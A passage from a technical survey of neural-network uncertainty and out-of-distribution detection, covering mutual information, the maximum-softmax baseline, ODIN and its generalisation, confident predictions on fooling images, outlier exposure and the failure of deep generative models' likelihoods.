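The second term is the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which measures how much the true label would reveal about which member to trust. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the members give the same prediction.

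Suppose an ensemble has four members and predicts one of two classes. In the first case, every member gives 50/50. In the second, two members give 99/1 and two give 1/99, so each member's prediction has an entropy of $-0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 0.01$, or about 0.08 bits.

| Predictions of the four members | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50, 50/50, 50/50, 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
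| 99/1, 99/1, 1/99, 1/99 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The difference between the two cases matters when choosing which examples to label. In the first case, a label would not favour any member over another, while in the second it would be strong evidence against two of the four. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) used such a decomposition to find informative examples when the noise varies between inputs. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same idea applied to galaxy images, using a Monte Carlo dropout classifier to select those with the highest mutual information for labelling.

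The algebra is exact, but it does not justify calling the expected entropy aleatoric and the mutual information epistemic. Suppose five networks trained on cats and dogs all classify a bicycle as 60% cat and 40% dog. The total entropy is 0.97 bits and the mutual information is zero, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as noise in the data, even though the networks are uncertain because they have never seen a bicycle. The expected entropy estimates noise only where the networks have learned the true probabilities, which they cannot have done far from their training data.

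Mutual information has a similar weakness because it depends on how the members were produced. With Monte Carlo dropout, a dropout rate of zero makes every pass identical, so the epistemic term vanishes even though the network has learned nothing new. In theory, epistemic uncertainty should be larger for networks with more parameters and for smaller training sets, but *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports the reverse for both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed in very large networks, in some cases even when they had little training data. A low value can therefore mean that the data are sufficient to determine the prediction, or only that the members resemble one another.

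## The maximum-softmax baseline and ODIN, 2016 to 2018

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both need several predictions for each input. Using the confidence of a single trained network, its maximum softmax probability (MSP), takes less computation. By 2016 researchers had good reason to distrust this measure, because networks could assign very high confidence to inputs that belonged to no class. MSP could still detect many unfamiliar inputs, and a method called ODIN improved on it without retraining the network.

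### Confident answers to meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that people could not recognise but that a network would label with high confidence. Their evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it randomly alters one of these images and runs the result through the network. The altered image replaces the current best image for any class in which it scores higher.

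One version of the search changed pixels independently and produced images like television static. The other used a small function to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition. Both versions found images that a small network trained on MNIST digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, although none of them looked like digits.

AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds of the search, the median confidence over all classes was 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The patterned images fooled the network more easily, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to its confidence on real photographs.

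Many of the patterned images contained a feature of the target class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. A classifier only has to learn what distinguishes one class from the others, so a distinctive feature can be enough for a high score even if the rest of the object is missing. Some images also fooled a second network with a different random initialization or architecture.

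Nguyen and colleagues tried to make MNIST networks harder to fool by adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class. The retrained network recognised the old fooling images, but a new search found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. These images came from a deliberate search, and a camera is unlikely to produce one by accident. They show that a network can be highly confident about an unfamiliar input, but not how often this happens with ordinary unfamiliar inputs.

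### Overconfidence on familiar photographs

Confidence can also mislead on inputs from the training distribution. Guo and colleagues compared the 110-layer network described earlier with LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, on CIFAR-100. LeNet was less accurate, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85%, compared with 16.5% for the 110-layer network. The ECE was between 4% and 10% on most of the image and text datasets they tried.

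They then varied one feature of the networks at a time. Calibration worsened with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (which standardises the signals between layers) and less weight decay. They suggest a mechanism but do not claim that these features cause miscalibration. The usual training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the predicted class. The network also becomes more confident on test images, including the ones it gets wrong.

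In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same test images rose. The network was becoming more accurate, but its probabilities were becoming less well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other studies corroborated some of these findings. Temperature scaling corrects most of the calibration error on familiar data, though it did less well in the 2019 tests under dataset shift.

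### A poor number but a useful ranking

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, agreed that softmax confidence is misleading when taken at face value. They attributed this to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But they showed that wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs tend to receive lower confidence than correct predictions on familiar inputs. Their method flags an input if its maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls below a threshold.

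Like the invented cat-and-dog network earlier, their digit classifier produced scores that were poor probabilities but ranked inputs well. It gave images of random Gaussian noise a mean MSP of 91%, which would be badly misleading if read as a 91% chance of being right. But the digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 90%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the idea on images, text and speech, with these results among others:

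| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean MSP on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | tweets | 81% | 80% |
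| *Wall Street Journal* text | weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The method also detected the classifiers' own errors, with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. These figures make the method look more useful than it is, because errors are rare. The MNIST classifier was wrong on 169 of the 10,000 test images. A threshold that caught 90% of these errors and also flagged 5% of the correct predictions would flag about 152 errors and 492 correct predictions, so fewer than one in four flagged cases would be an error.

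Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged cases that are real errors, averaged over thresholds. For errors on MNIST it was 48%, compared with 1.7% for a random detector, so the MSP was far better than chance but still produced many false alarms.

### Where the baseline fails

The weakest results in the table come from unfamiliar text that closely resembles the training data. The newsgroup classifier learned 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection, and posts on the other five served as unfamiliar inputs. These posts are near OOD because they come from the same collection as the training data, and the AUROC fell to 75%.

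The 61% came from a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that weblogs are closer in style to newspaper text than tweets are. The tagger also scores each word separately, and many words in a weblog would fit equally well in a newspaper. Weblogs and newspapers use the same parts of speech, so this is a covariate shift.

Speech recognition shows the same difficulty more clearly. Background noise more than doubled one recogniser's errors, and the MSP separated noisy recordings from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 98% for all eight kinds of noise. A second recogniser was more robust, with error rates of 29.69% on ordinary test speech and 30.43% on altered speech, and the MSP's AUROC for the same eight kinds of noise ranged from 68% to 94%. The MSP fell when an input disrupted the network's predictions, so it was much worse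 at detecting noise that the network handled well. This behaviour is useful for catching errors but is a defect when the goal is to recognise where an input comes from.

Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to show that a network contains other useful signals, so they added a component that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal representation. They trained a scorer on top of it to distinguish clean examples from artificially distorted ones. The average AUROC rose from 80% to 97% on the second recogniser and from 93% to 100% on MNIST.

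The speech result is more convincing than the MNIST result because the scorer was trained on synthetic noise and tested on recordings of places such as airports and restaurants. On MNIST, the training distortions included Gaussian noise, which was also one of the test sets. Most later work dropped the scorer but kept the plain MSP as the baseline for new detectors.

### How ODIN works

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Like the baseline, ODIN is a post-hoc detector, which means it computes a score from a trained network without retraining it. It extends the baseline by raising the softmax temperature to a very high value and slightly changing the input.

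Let $S(x; T)$ be the MSP of image $x$ at temperature $T$. ODIN first runs the network on the image, finds the top class and computes $S$ with $T = 1000$. It then calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big)$$

The step size $\varepsilon$ was 0.0014 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for CIFAR-100. Finally, ODIN runs the network on the altered image and accepts the input as familiar if $S(\tilde{x}; T)$ exceeds a threshold. An accepted input keeps the class the network gave the original image, so ODIN does not change the predicted classes. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass to compute the gradient, while the baseline needs only one forward pass.

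The high temperature changes which logits matter. At temperature 1, the MSP depends mostly on how far the top logit is above its closest rivals, since the exponential makes the contribution of the others tiny. Liang and colleagues used a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a short sum of simpler terms, to show what happens at high temperatures. With $K$ classes, the score is approximately

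$$S(x; T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \dfrac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \dfrac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

Here $U_1$ is the average gap between the top logit and each of the others, and $U_2$ is the average squared gap. The score increases with $U_1$ and decreases with $U_2$. As $T$ grows, the $U_2$ term becomes negligible and the ranking depends only on $U_1$.

This helps because familiar images tend to have a larger $U_1$ than unfamiliar ones, but also a larger $U_2$ at the same $U_1$. For a photograph of a dog, the "cat" logit may be close to the "dog" logit, while the "car" and "truck" logits are far below. An unfamiliar image may instead produce one fairly high logit and several similar lower ones. An invented example with four classes shows the effect.

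| Image | Logits | Score at $T=1$ | $U_1$ | Score at $T=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (dog) | 10, 8, 0, 0 | 0.881 | 7.33 | 0.2514 |
| Unfamiliar | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.948 | 4 | 0.2508 |

At temperature 1 the unfamiliar image scores higher, because "cat" is a close second for the dog photograph. At temperature 1,000 the order reverses. The scores are all just above one quarter and useless as probabilities, but detection depends only on their order. Guo and colleagues instead used temperature to make the probabilities match the accuracy. Raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little further difference in Liang and colleagues' tests.

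The change to the input works through the gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to each pixel. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the favourable direction changes the score by approximately

$$\log S(\tilde{x}; T) \approx \log S(x; T) + \varepsilon\, \big\|\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big\|_1$$

where the last term adds up the absolute responses of all the pixels. Liang and colleagues observed that familiar images tend to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the same score. If two images start level and one has a gradient four times as large, its log score rises four times as much. The approximation holds only for small steps, and detection became worse when $\varepsilon$ was too large. The method therefore rests on an empirical regularity, that networks respond more strongly to small changes in familiar images, and Liang and colleagues call for a better understanding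 of why.

### Large gains and some failures

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images included scenes from LSUN and photographs from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, cropped or shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. These results are for DenseNet, a network design in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers. Lower FPR95 is better.

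| Training data | Unfamiliar images | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% |

The result in the first row made ODIN known. On CIFAR-100 the gains were also large, but ODIN still classified more than half the resized images as in-distribution. Cropped images were easier to detect, probably because a crop shows only part of a scene and looks less like a CIFAR photograph. Liang and colleagues found that detection was generally harder when the statistical distance between the datasets was smaller.

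With the CIFAR-100 network, both methods accepted every Gaussian noise image as in-distribution. The baseline's AUROC was 30.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so noise usually scored higher than CIFAR-100 photographs. ODIN raised the AUROC only to 40.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported 88% for CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise with another network, so success on one kind of noise with one network does not guarantee success with other noise or networks.

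For uniform noise, the published FPR95 is also 100% with ODIN, but the AUROC beside it is 99.5%. One of the two must be wrong, because an FPR95 of 100% means that every noise image scores above the lowest 5% of photographs, and the AUROC then cannot exceed 95%.

### Tuning on unfamiliar images

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and step size by trying ten temperatures and 21 step sizes and keeping the pair with the lowest FPR95 on iSUN, a collection of 8,925 scene photographs. The detector was therefore tuned on examples of out-of-distribution images, whereas in deployment nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. iSUN was not one of the test sets, but LSUN was, and it also consists of scenes, so the tuning and test data were only partly separate.

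Liang and colleagues anticipated the objection by tuning on each of seven datasets in turn and testing on the others. They published this comparison only for the CIFAR-10 network, the easier case, where the choice of tuning dataset mattered little. Tuning on noise gave an FPR95 of 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet, the same as tuning on iSUN. The worst choice was cropped LSUN, which raised FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the baseline's 40.7%.

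Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) designed a test around the objection in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. It uses three datasets: one of familiar images, one of unfamiliar images for choosing a method's settings and threshold, and one of different unfamiliar images for the final evaluation. They tested each method on all 308 compatible combinations of datasets and measured accuracy on an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, where guessing scores 50%.

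An ordinary classifier trained to separate the first dataset from the second shows why a third dataset is necessary. It separated the first two almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the unfamiliar images came from a third dataset. It had learned what distinguished the first two datasets, which is much easier than recognising unfamiliar images in general.

ODIN did better than this classifier and was the best method on larger and more varied images. But its average accuracy there was below 80%, and the methods as a group scored between 60% and 78%. Most methods were much less accurate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Since the two datasets have the same number of images at the same size, the variety of the familiar data itself made detection harder.

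In the comparison, Monte Carlo dropout detected out-of-distribution inputs more accurately than a deep ensemble of five networks, but neither beat a simple classifier applied to the logits of one network. Networks that classified images more accurately were not better at detection.

These accuracies are not directly comparable with Liang and colleagues' results. FPR95 uses a threshold set on familiar images alone, while Shafaei and colleagues chose theirs partly on the second dataset. A method can therefore lose accuracy in their test because its threshold was chosen on different outliers, even if it ranks images well. Both sets of results are compatible with ODIN's settings transferring fairly well and the full detector, including its threshold, transferring less well. Someone deploying a detector also has to choose a threshold, and can avoid this problem by setting it on familiar data.

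### Generalized ODIN

In 2020 Hsu, Shen and colleagues, in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for unfamiliar images altogether. They began with an explanation of why softmax confidence is high on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained only on familiar data estimates the probability of each class on the assumption that the input is familiar. Write $d_{\text{in}}$ for that assumption and $y$ for the class. By the definition of conditional probability,

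$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

Suppose there is only a 10% chance that an input is familiar, and a 9% chance that it is both familiar and a cat. The classifier reports the ratio of the two, a 90% chance of "cat". The 9% and 10% are the useful quantities for detection, but an ordinary softmax outputs neither.

Hsu and colleagues therefore changed the last layer to compute each logit as a ratio, $f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x)$. In their preferred version, $h_i$ is the cosine similarity between the network's representation of the input and a learned vector for class $i$, and $g$ is a single number between 0 and 1. They trained the network with the ordinary loss on familiar images and used the largest $h_i$ as the detection score. They hoped that $h_i$ and $g$ would behave like the numerator and the denominator, but the training does not guarantee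 this. Since $g$ divides all the logits, it also acts as a temperature that the network sets separately for each input.

Generalized ODIN keeps ODIN's change to the input but uses the step size that most increases the average score of in-distribution validation images. ODIN can be applied to any trained classifier, while Generalized ODIN needs a network trained with a new last layer. On CIFAR-100, this layer lowered one network's accuracy from 78.5% to 75.8%.

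They also ran the original ODIN with its temperature fixed at 1,000 and its step size chosen in the new way, which gives some idea of how much tuning on unfamiliar images had contributed. On CIFAR-10 against resized TinyImageNet, the AUROC was 90.1%, compared with 98.5% in earlier tests with that tuning. Without it, ODIN had a lower AUROC than the plain baseline on five of the eight unfamiliar datasets tested against CIFAR-10. Part of the drop may come from a coarser search, which tried only six step sizes.

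On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the version tuned on unfamiliar images scored lower, at 85.2% against 91.1%, so this tuning did not always help. Generalized ODIN scored 98.6% on that pair and at least 95% on all the standard tests.

Those tests mix new classes with differences in style and image processing. To separate the two, Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 classes in several styles. They could then test the network on new classes, a new style or both. They called a change of style alone, which is a form of covariate shift, non-semantic shift. The table gives AUROCs for each method, none of which was tuned on unfamiliar images.

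| Test images | Shift | Baseline | ODIN | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | semantic | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of known classes | covariate | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of new classes | both | 81.8% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings of known classes | covariate | 78.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Quick drawings of new classes | both | 80.5% | 96.9% | 97.4% |

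Semantic shift alone was the hardest case, and the plain baseline had the best AUROC on it. Most of the newer methods' advantage came from detecting changes in style. Generalized ODIN's AUROC rose by 19 points when sketches of new classes replaced photographs of new classes, but by less than 5 when they replaced sketches of known classes. Part of the progress on the CIFAR tests may therefore have come from detecting how images were made, which is not always useful, since a network may still classify a sketch of a known class correctly. With thresholds set to accept 95% of photographs of known classes, the 2016 baseline, ODIN and Generalized ODIN each also accepted about 85% of photographs of new classes.

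## Outlier exposure and the failure of density models, 2018 to 2019

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) and ODIN both score inputs using a network trained only on familiar data. A theorem published in 2018 showed that such scores fail on inputs far enough from that data. By then, researchers were testing two alternatives. One was to train the classifier to give uncertain predictions on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the other was to train a separate model to estimate how probable an input is.

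### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied classifiers built from ReLU units. For any input, some units pass their value on and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, each layer only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

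Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and the softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1.

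If a network has two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5 times the distance $d$ from the data, its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.5d})$.

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

A high softmax temperature does not prevent this. Dividing the logits by 1,000, as ODIN does, gives the same confidences at distances a thousand times greater.

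The theorem has three conditions. First, no two classes may have identical $v_k$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues expect to be true of any normally trained network. Second, the result holds for almost every direction, but not for the exceptional ones in which two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit. Third, inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not guarantee high confidence on any valid image. It also does not specify how far from the data an input must be, or cover inputs close to the data, where a photograph of an unknown class may well lie. It applies to single networks, so the average prediction of an ensemble can remain uncertain if its members are confident in different classes.

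Hein and colleagues tested the effect by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. A network can therefore be confident on meaningless inputs within the valid range, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

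In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only to inputs near one training example. Far from all the training examples, the logits become nearly equal and each of $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues could not offer a similar guarantee for deep networks, so they changed the training. Their method adds noise images to each batch, searches near each one for the point where the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence there.

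This raised a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC for detecting house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1% without reducing its accuracy. Learning to be uncertain about noise did not help the network recognise near-OOD inputs such as CIFAR-100 images, whose classes are unfamiliar but similar to those in CIFAR-10. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 85.6% before and 85.2% after.

### Real outliers instead of noise

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images and text in place of noise. They fine-tuned a trained classifier on its original data together with a large auxiliary set of outliers. If $f_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$, the training minimises

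$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on familiar examples $x$ with labels $y$. The second is a penalty on the outliers $x'$, which is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the penalty is 2.30 for an even prediction and 4.15 for a prediction of 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the detector is still MSP.

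For networks trained on CIFAR or SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For networks trained on TinyImageNet or Places365 (photographs of scenes), they came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. For text classifiers, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia.

To keep the test data unseen, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every tiny image that also appears in CIFAR and every ImageNet picture in the standard 1,000-class version. They chose $\lambda$ using artificial outliers, such as photographs cut into squares and rearranged, rather than the test sets.

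Removing duplicates from the tiny images does not remove other pictures of the same classes, so some test outliers in the original experiments may have been new pictures of classes the network had already seen as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues later released a cleaned set of 300,000 images from which they had also removed anything belonging to the CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes.

The table gives averages over each network's test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues reverse the definition of FPR95 given earlier. Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs, so lower is still better.

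| Training data | FPR95 (reversed), MSP | FPR95 (reversed), outlier exposure | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, and a network trained with outliers from the start had an error of 4.26%. The average AUROC for a classifier of newsgroup posts also rose, from 82.7% to 97.7%.

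### How far the caution extends

The method is useful only if a network that has learned to be uncertain about one set of outliers is also uncertain about others. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the auxiliary data as a surrogate for the real OOD data, which nobody has at training time. The averages above include noise and computer-generated shapes, so results on individual test sets better show how well the surrogate works.

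| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | icons and emojis | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 72.8% | 97.9% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows support the claim. Training the house-number classifier to be less confident on photographs of natural scenes also improved its detection of emojis, although the baseline already detected them well.

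The evidence that outlier exposure helps detect near-OOD inputs is mixed. Training with ImageNet outliers barely improved a scene classifier's detection of 69 kinds of scene outside the 365 it was trained on, and outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-100 network's detection of CIFAR-10 images by 0.3 points. The TinyImageNet network improved more, but its auxiliary and test outliers both came from ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise how those pictures were prepared as well as that their classes were new.

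*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises the concern that a detector trained with outliers from a different dataset can overfit to the covariate shift between the two datasets and then perform poorly on unknown classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that outlier exposure does not fix the underlying problem, because the classifier's uncertainty is still about the label and not about whether the input came from a different distribution.

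### Which outliers help

Hendrycks and colleagues found that real outliers worked better than synthetic ones. When they used noisy copies of the training images as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. They also tried images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images. This GAN was trained to generate examples near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 88.1% for the plain classifier, 89.6% with the GAN's images and 97.2% with real outliers.

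The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images made detection only negligibly worse. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision–recall curve was 78.5% when the outliers came from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% when they came from 30, and it barely rose with more classes. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

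Outliers should also resemble the familiar data in superficial ways. If Wikipedia sentences are formatted differently from the training text, the network can learn to detect the formatting. Hendrycks and colleagues obtained much better text detectors after removing such cues. Concentrating on the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made detection of noise slightly worse.

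*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared house numbers, CIFAR-10 and artificially generated near-OOD images as training outliers for CIFAR-100 networks, using TinyImageNet for testing. Training on near-OOD images gave better results.

### Later variants

One line of work changed the loss. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained on the same tiny images but penalised the sum of the absolute differences between each class probability and $1/K$. They added a second penalty to keep the network's average confidence on familiar examples close to its training accuracy $A$:

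$$\lambda_1 \Big(A - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_k f_k(x)\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{x'} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big|\frac{1}{K} - f_k(x')\Big|$$

For CIFAR-100, this raised the average AUROC from 87.9% to 91.8% and lowered the reversed FPR95 from 38.5% to 28.9%.

Other researchers tried to do without collected outliers. One method, VOS, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class in the network's internal representation and draws artificial outliers from the low-probability edges of these distributions. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) lists several successors, including one that drops the Gaussian assumption and a 2025 method that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling technique, to generate more varied outliers. These methods don't have to produce whole images, which was difficult for the GAN, but their outliers can contain only features that the network already represents.

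*BootOOD* (2025) also creates its outliers from the network's representations of familiar data. It avoids external outlier collections because even a carefully chosen one may miss the fine distinctions that matter for near OOD, and because a classifier that has to accommodate a wide variety of outliers may become less accurate on familiar inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) takes the opposite approach, placing synthetic objects directly into street photographs so that the detector learns to find known and unknown objects without real OOD examples. The paper repeats the warning that performance drops when the training outliers do not resemble the anomalies the detector later encounters. Eight years of variants have produced better outliers, but developers still have to guess what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

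### A model of the inputs

Estimating the probability density of the inputs themselves avoids this guess. A generative model learns a density $p(x)$ from the training inputs, without labels, and a detector rejects any input whose density is too low. Bishop had proposed this in his 1994 work on novelty detection, and by 2018 there were deep networks that could compute such densities for images. PixelCNN, for example, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. Glow, a flow model, transforms an image reversibly into a set of numbers with a simple known distribution. Its density is

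$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where $f$ is the transformation, $p_z$ is the simple distribution, and the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or shrinks the space around $x$.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so lower scores mean higher likelihood.

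| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than new images of the kind they were trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejects images with low likelihood would reject the CIFAR-10 photographs and accept the house numbers.

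PixelCNN and variational autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers, and averaging five Glow models did not fix the problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues independently found the same failure with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers was 15.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

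### Low-level statistics or typical sets

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to simple statistics of the pixels. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ that of the unfamiliar data, with the same mean $x_0$ and with covariances $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$. Approximating the log-likelihood by a quadratic around $x_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,\big(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*}\big)\Big\}$$

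If the log-density curves downwards, as at the top of a hill, the unfamiliar data get a higher likelihood whenever they vary less. For example, under a one-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1, data drawn from it have an average log-density of −1.42. Data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 lie closer to the peak and average −1.04, even though they come from a different distribution.

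Images of house numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 images and a smaller variance in all three colour channels, so they "sit inside of" CIFAR-10, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it. Their explanation also predicts that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, will raise their likelihood, and it did. The derivation is rough, because it assumes equal means and covers only a restricted form of Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, but the unrestricted form behaved the same way.

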